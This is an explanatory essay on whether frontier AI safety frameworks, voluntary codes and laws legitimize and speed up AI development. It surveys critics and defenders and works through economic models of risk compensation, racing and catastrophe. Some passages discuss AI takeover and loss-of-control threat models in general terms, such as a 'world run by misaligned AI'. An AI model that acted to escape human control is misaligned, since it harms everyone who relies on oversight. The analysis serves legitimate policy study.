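# Do AI safety standards legitimize and speed up the activities they govern?

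## What are AI safety standards, and why would anyone fear them?

AI safety standards are rules for managing the risk that an advanced AI system causes severe harm, for instance by helping somebody build a biological weapon. The companies that develop the systems write most of these rules themselves. Since 2023 they have published their own safety documents and signed joint pledges at the request of governments, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to build on both. Supporters expect the standards to make AI development less dangerous, but some critics fear they will make it more dangerous. These critics think a safety document makes a dangerous activity look acceptable, so investors, politicians and the public let it go ahead faster than they otherwise would.

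### What a company writes down

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more did so later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most useful inventory of these frameworks, lists nine elements that recur in them.

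| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it, of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on what users can get the model to do | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 |
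| Halting development | Conditions for not developing such a model any further | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the framework | 12 |

Every company promises safeguards on release, some form of oversight and future revisions. Four of the twelve name no condition under which they would stop developing a model. The revisions are frequent. The count covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but by July 2026 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

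For example, in the version of its framework that METR examined, OpenAI sets a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it by giving novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests its models against this threshold. If a model reaches it, the company may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have security controls in place during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until its safeguards are good enough.

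The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a rule of this kind an if-then commitment, meaning that the company will take a given step if a test shows a given capability. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers announced either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

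However, much depends on the wording, especially the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model's unique contribution shrinks once competitors have released something similar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all lower their standards together without any single company seeming to add much danger.

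The same study scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn from a risk-management scheme by Siméon Campos and others that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so higher scores were achievable. On the decisions that would cost companies most, such as pausing development, Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often no clear statement of who makes the final decision. The study scored only what companies had written, and they may do more or less in practice.

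### Codes, laws and the ground between them

A voluntary code is a set of safety commitments that several companies make without being legally bound by them. Examples include the commitments fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023, the promises made in Seoul, and the pledges seventeen Chinese companies made through an industry alliance in December 2024. A code is usually shorter and vaguer than a framework because many firms have to agree on it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) raises the suspicion that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

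A binding law differs in that a public authority can punish a company for breaking it. Lawmakers have made this distinction less clear by writing frameworks into law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The state sets the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides much of the substance, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate.

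### The vocabulary of the dispute

The fear that safety measures backfire is much older than AI, and researchers in other fields already have terms for its parts.

Harm reduction means making a risky activity less harmful without requiring people to stop it. Giving clean needles to people who inject drugs is the standard example. A frontier safety framework is mostly harm reduction, since the company takes precautions while it continues to build more capable models. The clauses on halting development are the exception, because they set a point at which the activity itself should stop, at least for a while. Much of the argument below is about whether anyone should believe those clauses.

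Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to better protection, as when a driver speeds up because the car has good brakes. An AI company would do this if it released a stronger model because it trusted its new filters.

The remaining terms concern onlookers. Normalization happens when people, including those who do not yet take part in an activity, come to see it as ordinary or acceptable. Legitimacy is outsiders' belief that an organisation's conduct is proper, which brings the organisation support and lowers resistance to it. Displacement of law happens when a voluntary code reduces the demand for a binding rule or the chance of getting one. A company could be scrupulous about its own risks, with no risk compensation, and still gain legitimacy that helps the whole industry avoid regulation. Critics of frameworks have mostly been concerned with this possibility.

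### The case against frameworks

The public dispute began in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its framework and shortly before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit. Participants were arguing about one published framework and one template. Companies have since rewritten many of the disputed clauses, but the arguments made that autumn still shape the debate.

Some of the criticism concerned the phrase "responsible scaling". Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2023 people used the name for all such documents. Scaling means building ever larger and more capable models, chiefly by using more computing power. Critics from risk management objected that, before anyone has run a test, the name already implies that scaling will continue and leaves out the option of a long pause. The physicist Max Tegmark said that the phrase "sounds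 like it came from the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal'". The risk management critics also worried that politicians cannot easily tell a strict policy from a lax one when the difference lies in technical detail. They thought such politicians would choose the lax one because it seems to offer safety without slowing progress.

Andrea Miotti (2023), writing for the campaign group Control AI, opened a longer attack, *Taking control*, with Tegmark's line. Miotti's main complaint was that frameworks put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe before switching it on. Under a framework, Miotti argued, a company may carry on until a test shows that its model is already dangerous, which is too late if the danger is extinction. Miotti also objected to a clause that let a company set aside its own limits if the company itself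 judged that a reckless competitor posed a greater danger. Anthropic also admitted that it did not yet know which safeguards would be enough for the most capable models. Miotti wanted governments to ban training above a fixed amount of computing power, roughly that used for the ChatGPT of the time, except within a single international project.

Anthropic partly addressed the first complaint in a later version of its policy, which required staff to make a positive case that a model was still well short of a threshold. The escape clause is harder to defend, because a promise that lapses when a rival misbehaves gives little protection in a race.

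None of this shows that frameworks speed anything up, since a weak safety measure might simply be useless. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) gave a reason to think they do in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused supporters of frameworks of helping to "safety-wash" scaling, or presenting as safety something that does little to reduce risk. In their account, a respectable middle option changes how people hear the demand to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the new policy to present a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. Politicians and investors then told Leahy and Alfour that nobody needed to stop, because there was evidently an acceptable way to continue.

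Their evidence came from their own conversations, and people who campaign for a ban are likely to remember the rebuffs. They also said that supporting a framework in public while privately preferring a halt was lying. One reader objected that somebody can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. That is a good answer to the accusation of lying, but it doesn't address the claim about effects, because even a sincere compromise can weaken the more radical demand.

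Campaigners have continued to ask for a pause. PauseAI is the largest grassroots group that describes itself as campaigning for one. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* reports that the group has an organised presence in more than fifteen countries, on about $600,000 since 2023. PauseAI believes legislators do not act because no group of voters demands it. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. If PauseAI is right, its campaign depends on public concern, which is scarce, and safety frameworks harm the campaign only to the extent that they reassure the public.

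The most careful version of the charge is a 2025 paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing research group that considers advanced AI likely to end in disaster. The three wrote for themselves and not for the whole institute. They read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none of the companies estimates the total risk it is creating. Each company lists dangers that it can foresee, sets a threshold for each and tests for it. This leaves out the chance that the list is incomplete, that a test misses an ability the model has, or that a safeguard fails. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because better prompting or further training may bring it out later.

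To make the point, the three authors copied sentences from the frameworks and inserted the words they thought were missing. They added "we believe" before Anthropic's statement that its current safety standard was appropriate for all its models. Where Google DeepMind described measures for models that "pose risks," they inserted "we assess to" before "pose." These small edits show how easily a judgment can be written as a fact.

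Collman and colleagues attribute this to pressure on the companies. They argue that an honest estimate of total risk would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

The factual premise is well supported. Bengio and colleagues also report that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical thresholds for risk, and Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The title's claim that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence is less secure, because it depends on how people read them, and the three authors studied only the documents. An investor might take the missing numbers as a sign that all is well,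 or that the company doesn't know how large its risks are.

### The case for them

Even the three best-known defences from 2023 don't present a framework as enough to make AI safe, and all three call for regulation. Their authors had a stake in the debate, as two of them acknowledged.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for starting again. A framework can contain that condition. The company promises to stop scaling when a model shows certain abilities, and to resume only when it can meet a certain standard of safety. Hubinger described how this might work out. Promises are easier to make while the burdens still lie in the future, so companies make them early. Governments see a working system and turn it into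 hard law. By the time models are capable enough to threaten human control, the law blocks developers until they can show that they understand what their models are doing.

Companies come first in this sequence because Hubinger thought governments find it hard to act on a general call for a pause, but are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of firms have accepted a standard and the rest are charging ahead. The plan therefore needs most firms to adopt serious policies and the state to then step in. One commenter returned to the post at the start of 2025 and judged that both conditions looked less likely, noting that even Anthropic had still not set out what its next safety level would require. On this reading, the post's title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies enforced through international regulation.

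Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready* (2023), came closer to the critics' position. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at more than 10% if such AI arrived soon. He would have chosen a global pause backed by regulation, but nobody was offering one. He argued that pushing for a pause might produce only a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs in one country, while researchers moved abroad and chips kept improving. When the ban ended, development could speed up sharply. Frameworks seemed more promising to him because people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that some test result would justify stopping. That agreement would make good regulation easier to design and pass.

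Karnofsky also named the danger at issue here, that governments might see frameworks as sufficient and refrain from regulating. He considers the risk low. Where political support for regulation is strong, he expects legislators to treat the industry's own standards as a minimum and go beyond them. Where there is little support, he thinks a conditional pause in an industry standard is better than nothing. A weakness of this reply is that it treats political support as given. The critics say that frameworks reduce support by calming people who would otherwise have demanded a law. If that is true, frameworks make low support more common, and Karnofsky's comparison leaves out their main harm.

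Defenders of the standards also use the word "legitimize". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that frameworks "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". They also give regulators a model to copy and experience to draw on. Critics expect the same documents to legitimize scaling. Both could happen, and the question would then be which effect is larger. Christiano treated this as an empirical question and said that evidence that frameworks made regulation harder would give him "significant reservations". He guessed that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold, but granted that the remaining risk could still be too high to call the result "responsible". On this view, the name might create a false sense of security.

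Part of the prediction has come true. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules and for new laws in California and New York. This doesn't show whether stronger laws would have passed without the frameworks.

A further defence is that development would go on regardless. If one careful company slows down, less careful ones take the lead and build the same technology. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some firms not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky added that bringing about a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies. This differs considerably from the view in Hubinger's title, which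 suggests that the defenders of 2023 were not all defending the same thing.

The argument that AI development would continue regardless is about what happens when a single company stops. It implies that frameworks can hardly speed up development, since competition already sets the pace. But the critics are worried about the whole industry, and about whether governments would have restrained every company if the frameworks hadn't existed. A company's belief that its rivals will continue is not evidence of what governments would have done.

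### Three claims to test

The critics' conclusion follows only if three claims are all true, and each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

The claim that standards confer legitimacy is about what people outside a company believe. Testing it requires comparing those beliefs with what people would have believed if the company had published no framework and signed no code. Leahy and Alfour assume that standards confer legitimacy, and so do Collman and colleagues. Standards could also have the opposite effect. Someone who learns from a framework that a company tests its chatbot for help with biological weapons may well come away more alarmed.

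Legitimacy speeds up development only if it brings developers something whose absence would otherwise hold them back: money, skilled staff, customers or freedom from a strict law. If companies are already moving as fast as their chips and engineers allow, and no such law was coming, more approval changes very little. If Christiano is right that frameworks make regulation easier to introduce, they might even slow development.

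For the critics to be right, the extra speed must add more harm than the safety measures prevent. A framework that leads a company to guard its models against theft, or stop them from helping with weapons, reduces the expected harm from each model. Faster development adds harm because more capable models arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. The critics would have to show an enormous acceleration if a policy cut risk tenfold, as Christiano hoped a very good one might. The frameworks that companies have published fall far short of that ideal, and if they reduce risk only a little, a small acceleration would be enough to cancel the benefit.

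## How could a safety standard speed up what it governs?

How much acceleration would cancel a safety gain is partly a matter of arithmetic. Drug policy researchers have done similar calculations since the 1990s because they faced a similar dispute. Supporters of needle exchanges pointed out that clean needles make each injection less dangerous, and opponents replied that people might inject more. Both could be right, in which case the net effect on harm depends on which change is larger.

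### The amount of an activity and the harm in each unit

In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun set out three ways of dealing with a risky behaviour. A government can discourage people from taking it up, persuade those who do it to do it less, or make it less harmful. MacCoun thought these could be combined, but recognised that one can work against another. In his view, people who complain that harm reduction "sends the wrong message" are responding partly to a real trade-off and partly to more symbolic concerns.

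MacCoun and Peter Reuter, who also studies drug policy, later put the trade-off into a formula, which the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) applied to tobacco:

Total harm = harm per use × uses per person × number of people

The three numbers are linked. If a habit becomes less harmful, people may be more willing to start, slower to quit and more likely to relapse. Those decisions depend on how dangerous people think the habit is, which can change even when the actual danger does not.

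In the AI case, the number of people corresponds to the number of companies building frontier models, and uses per person to the number of such models each company builds. A frontier safety framework is meant to reduce the remaining term, the expected harm from each model. Small increases in the other two terms can cancel a sizable reduction in this one. If a standard makes each model 20% less harmful, but 10% more companies enter the field and each builds 15% more models, total harm rises by about 1%.

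Suppose a standard cuts harm per unit of activity by a fraction r while the activity grows by a fraction g. Total harm is then (1 − r)(1 + g) times its old level. The safety gain disappears when that product equals 1, which happens at a break-even growth of g = r/(1 − r). Break-even growth is 25% for a 20% cut in harm per unit and 100% for a 50% cut. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of the Australian state of New South Wales, gives the example of a measure that makes each use of a drug 10% less harmful but increases use by 20%. That growth is above break-even, so total harm rises by 8%.

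By the same formula, activity would have to grow tenfold to cancel the tenfold cut in risk that Christiano hoped for, but only slightly more than 5% to cancel a 5% cut.

Estimating the numbers is harder than doing the sum, even for drugs. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, showed that use and harm can move in opposite directions. American surveys found far fewer people using cocaine while hospitals recorded many more emergency visits involving it, probably because casual users had stopped and heavy users had not. Caulkins and Reuter also saw no way to add up different harms, since battered children and burglaries have no common unit. They still recommended minimising total harm, and would sometimes have accepted more drug use if it was substantially less harmful. For AI, there isn't even a rough estimate of r, because of the gap that Collman and colleagues found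 in the companies' estimates of risk.

The sum also treats growth as a single step, but extra use can lead to further use. *When in a drug epidemic should the policy objective switch*, a modelling study, found that harm reduction could under certain conditions "tip" an epidemic towards a high level of use. The results suggested that harm reduction may always have been effective for injecting drug use in Australia, but may not have been for cocaine in the United States in earlier years. An industry could tip in a similar way if early investment attracts more investment.

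In *Harm Reduction*, Cawley and Dragone (2023) modelled safer substitutes, such as e-cigarettes for smokers and methadone for heroin users. Whether health improves depends on how enjoyable and addictive the substitute is, and on how much people use it instead of the original. The main benefit comes from users who switch, while the main danger is that abstainers will start using the substitute. A safety framework doesn't offer a company a substitute for building frontier models. The company keeps building them, with precautions, so all the benefit has to come from the precautions or from a clause that makes it stop.

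A health department can add up overdoses and change its policy if deaths rise. A catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control could happen only once, and nobody could correct the policy afterwards. Adding the probabilities of disaster from separate models also overstates the total risk. Two models that each carry a 50% chance of disaster together carry a 75% chance, not 100%, assuming the risks are independent. The error is small when the risks are small, and a careful analyst could correct for it.

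A worse problem with the break-even sum is that it counts all models as identical units. When AI development speeds up, companies produce stronger models sooner, as well as more of them. The danger of each model depends on how strong it is and on what people have learned by then about controlling it. If every model always carried the same 1% risk, disaster would be almost certain in the long run at any speed, and acceleration would only make it happen sooner. The outcome therefore depends on whether safety keeps pace with capability, which the sum leaves out.

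### A company that spends its extra safety

The economist Philip Trammell has a model that contains both and is small enough to solve by hand. It has one AI company, the lab, and outsiders who do safety work. The outsiders first produce an amount of safety S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable to make its system or how widely to deploy it.

The chance that the world survives is exp(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work. With no capability, survival is certain. More capability lowers the chance, and more safety work slows that decline. If S and C both double, the chance stays the same.

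The lab's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + k if the world survives. The payoff includes capability, C, directly because Trammell measures it in units of benefit to the lab. The constant k is the value the lab places on a world without advanced AI, compared with a catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather live without AI than die from it.

The lab's expected utility is the chance of survival times the payoff, or exp(−C/S)(C + k). As capability C rises, the payoff grows at a fractional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a fractional rate of 1/S. Expected utility is highest where these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the lab builds nothing.

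Now let k be 1. With S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and everyone's chance of survival is exp(−1/2), about 61%. Suppose the outsiders double their safety work to S = 4. The lab then chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival drops to exp(−3/4), about 47%. The lab has not made a mistake given its own goals, since its expected utility has risen from about 1.2 to 1.9.

The reason is k, the value the lab places on life without AI relative to a catastrophe. When safety is poor, the lab can't gain much from AI without great danger, so the ordinary world is a large part of what it stands to lose, and it takes care. Better safety makes a larger gain worth pursuing. The ordinary world then matters less by comparison, and the lab accepts a risk it would have refused before. If k is zero, the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. More safety work raises that chance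 only if k is below zero, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

Much of this depends on the assumption that more capability always brings more benefit. Aviation shows what happens when the benefits are limited. Hardly anyone would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements probably increased the number of deaths by making flying popular. Later improvements cut the risk of each flight, because airlines and passengers had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Trammell gets the same pattern by putting a ceiling on C. The table gives the chance of survival for k = 1 when the lab can choose any level of capability, when capability is capped at C = 3, and when it is fixed at C = 1.

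| Safety work (S) | Free choice of C | Ceiling at C = 3 | C fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% | 88% |

### Is anyone holding back?

The last column shows the main objection to applying this model to AI today. Extra safety work leads a lab to build more capable systems only if fear of an accident was holding it back. If the lab already builds the strongest systems that its chips, money and engineers allow, C stays the same. Doubling safety work then raises survival from 61% to 78%, instead of lowering it to 47%.

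The dispute therefore depends on how far the companies are from what they would do if safety were no concern. Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI. The guess offered with the model is that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but might show more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The frameworks' record is mixed. The safeguards that several developers added as a precaution in 2025 were a kind of restraint, though they mostly restricted what users could do with the models, but Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

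A defender who says that companies are already moving as fast as they can has a good reply to the fear of risk compensation, but also concedes that the frameworks are not slowing them down. A critic who describes the companies as reckless has trouble arguing for risk compensation, because reckless companies have little caution left for a safety measure to remove. The critic can still argue that restraint will come from governments or investors and that a standard will weaken it, but that is a different mechanism from Trammell's.

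The lab's beliefs about safety matter as much as safety itself. Suppose that real safety stays at 2, but a framework leads the lab to believe it has risen to 4. The lab chooses C = 3, as before, and the true chance of survival falls to exp(−3/2), about 22%. This is worse than a real rise in safety because the lab takes the same extra risk without the added protection. That is a strong reason to worry about safetywashing, if companies believe their own documents. It also supports the tests at the centre of most frameworks. A lab that wrongly believed S was 4, and learned from a test that it was 2, would go back to C = 1 and restore the chance of survival to 61%.

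The form of the safety measure matters too. In the basic model, safety work encourages the lab to build more capability, because doubling S lets it have twice the capability at the same risk. Work that protects the medium-strength system a company was going to release anyway, without making a much stronger one any safer, gives the company less reason to go further. A rule that both raises S and caps C leaves even less room to do so. A framework with a firm condition for halting development would be such a rule, but one under which the company "may consider" a halt would not.

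How people respond in practice has to be measured. In road safety, most researchers after the first famous study found that riskier driving offsets only part of the safety gain.

### The climber and the chalk

In Trammell's argument, safety work does harm only if the lab changes its behaviour. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give an argument in *AI Safety* that doesn't require this. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground, is sure to fall, and wants chalk for her hands. The chalk will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall, so if a friend gives it to her, she will die instead of breaking an ankle.

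They then replace the climber with AI. They assume that a safety failure will happen eventually, that the first failure will be worse the more powerful the system is, and that safety measures postpone that failure until systems are more powerful. Anyone who accepts all three assumptions, and agrees that one should not do what one expects to make things worse, has to conclude that safety measures are harmful. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, apparently sound reasoning with an implausible conclusion, and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They do not extend it to sterile scalpels or aircraft maintenance checklists, because those don't obviously make the thing they protect more dangerous over time.

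The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose instead that chalk lowers the climber's chance of ever falling from 100% to 40% but doubles the damage if she does fall. Her expected damage is then a fifth lower than without chalk. If chalk lowers the chance only to 60%, her expected damage is a fifth higher. The calculation is the same as for break-even growth, with the severity of the accident in place of the amount of activity, and again nobody has the numbers it requires.

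Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could ever be good enough, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also needs fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. They add that if safety and danger grow together, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for disaster. These are reasons to expect accidents, but they don't establish that a disaster on the largest scale is certain. Elsewhere in the paper, they call complete confidence in an AI Armageddon unwarranted, since a superintelligent system might ignore humanity.

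The claim that later failures are worse holds only up to a point, according to a footnote in the paper. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, more height makes no difference. If AI systems reach a level at which failure would kill everyone, delaying it further doesn't make it worse and gives people more time.

Counting only the first failure is also a problem, as the paper's own counterexample shows. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is still plainly the right thing to do. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That may be true, but then the case against safety depends on a political prediction that a small disaster would stop or slow the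 progression to larger ones.

Unlike a climber who falls, AI developers don't have to start again from the bottom after an accident. They still have their models, chips and knowledge. Unless the accident leads someone to impose a halt, the next one will involve AI that is at least as capable, and withholding safety measures will have added a small disaster without preventing a large one.

A narrower version of the argument survives and is still useful. Some safety measures are like a climber's chalk, because they make a system reliable enough for people to give it more power. Others are like handles fixed to the cliff, an example the three philosophers themselves consider, which help the climber up but also let her catch hold if she falls. A commitment to stop at a certain height is neither of these, and the argument gives no reason to oppose it.

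### What going slower does

The critics assume that faster development is more dangerous. The philosophers' example makes that less obvious, because a slower climber spends longer on the cliff. The most explicit treatment of the question is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

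Gan's model has two sources of danger. Keeping a powerful system in use adds danger every month. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds danger at each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both. In the baseline, a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

Going slower therefore has two opposite effects. Developers reach each level knowing more about safety, but everyone spends more months exposed to existing systems. Gan's monthly risks add up to 1.39 in the baseline, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the racing speed Gan uses for competing companies, one more month of delay takes about 0.11 off that total through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.08. If the whole period lasts nine months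 instead of eighteen, the exposure effect more than doubles and the advantage of delay shrinks. If safety research teaches nothing, every month of delay increases the risk.

This means a standard lowers the risk if it slows capability research while safety research continues, but could raise the risk if it slows both. Neither side of the dispute usually states this condition. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whether or not stronger AI systems are available to study. If researchers can learn how to control a powerful system only once they have one, delay helps less than Gan's model implies.

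Gan also finds risk compensation, though much less than Trammell does. If safety research became 25% more productive and speed stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But three competing companies respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, their response cancels up to about a third of the gain. Unlike Trammell's lab, they are limited by how much computing power they have.

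The numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't be evidence that they race that fast. It is useful for showing how the effects fit together, and the main comparison between racing and restraint has the same direction when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

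### Faster development with no change in the risk

In both economic models, developers respond to safety. Leahy and Alfour were worried about investors, politicians and the public instead. A standard could change how all these people behave by changing what they believe, even if it made no system safer or more dangerous.

A safety standard could speed up AI development most directly by attracting money. One step in Cappelen and colleagues' argument is that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which pays for faster progress. But extra money does not have to make development more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If computing power becomes cheaper for everybody, they buy more for both purposes, and the chance of disaster rises only if better performance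 makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve. When performance and safety respond equally well to computing power, safety falls if a 1% gain in performance undoes more than 1% of it. Cheaper capital would presumably have much the same effect. Nobody has measured whether AI is above or below that threshold, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

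A standard's effect on safety also depends on who profits from it. The standard might win approval for the one careful company that adopts it, but Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more careful developer often doesn't improve safety. A small subsidy to a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rivals can make the race closer and lower overall safety. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rivals can no longer compete and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. So the modest commercial advantage that a company might hope to gain from a good framework could do harm.

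A voluntary standard can also displace a law that would have limited the activity, which requires no extra money or faster work. In Trammell's model, with safety work at 4, a legal ceiling of C = 1 gives a 78% chance of survival. If legislators decide that a voluntary code makes the ceiling unnecessary, the chance falls to 47%, even though the company keeps every promise in the code.

The possible loss is even larger in Gan's model. The three companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months if they race. Under a research rule that binds all three and is chosen for the best joint result, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 6%. That rule leaves almost no computing power for capability research. A milder rule that allowed at most a year's delay would only lower the chance to 47%. Gan compares such rules with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,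 a voluntary code that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but nothing about speed. Even if audits led every company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, racing would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe.

On these figures, the accord does some good by itself but great harm if it replaces a strict common rule. The figures don't show whether any government would have passed such a rule. Gan notes that the accord's text allows for its steps to become law later, as Hubinger and Karnofsky hoped would happen with voluntary standards. But a law that only copied the accord would still let each company choose its speed.

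The Institute of Medicine described how people who think tobacco has become safer may start using it, or may not bother to quit. A safety standard could reassure a developer's staff and customers in a similar way. An engineer with doubts about building frontier models might join a company, or stay at one, because it has a safety framework. A bank or hospital might buy a system that it would otherwise have considered too risky. The developer would gain talent and revenue. The effect of the added staff on safety is harder to predict, because the engineers most likely to be swayed by a framework are those who care about safety, and a company that kept them might be more careful than one staffed only by people without such doubts.

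All these routes depend on restraint by outsiders, so they can work even if companies already build as fast as they can. For example, a company working at the limit of its budget can still go faster if investors give it more money.

### How standards could slow development instead

Standards also impose burdens, most obviously by diverting computing power and staff time from building stronger models to testing and security. How much this slows a company depends on where it takes those resources from. In Gan's scenario with a 25% safety share, the companies take the computing power from their customers and increase their research. That result is largely due to the simplifying assumption that serving customers brings in no income. Real companies need that income, so they would probably take some of the resources from research.

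A framework that requires tests and safeguards before release also delays the product and its revenue. Training can continue in the meantime, so a rule about release may slow the spread of one model without slowing development of the next. Slowing development would require a condition on development itself, which not every framework has.

The largest possible slowdown comes from agreement among rivals, and a company that slows down alone achieves rather little. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A simple promise by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each could improve its chance of winning the market by breaking it.

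A safety promise might speed up the activity it governs if there is a penalty for breaking it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this with an evolutionary game, a model in which players copy the strategies of those who do well. Pairs of teams race for a large prize. In each round, a team can take precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won.

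Whether it is better to take precautions depends on the risk of disaster and on how much speed a team gains by skipping them. If skipping them makes a team 50% faster, teams take precautions without encouragement when the risk is above about 78%. When the risk is below about 33%, skipping precautions is better for each team and for the group. Between those values, the teams would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness spreads because it helps teams win races.

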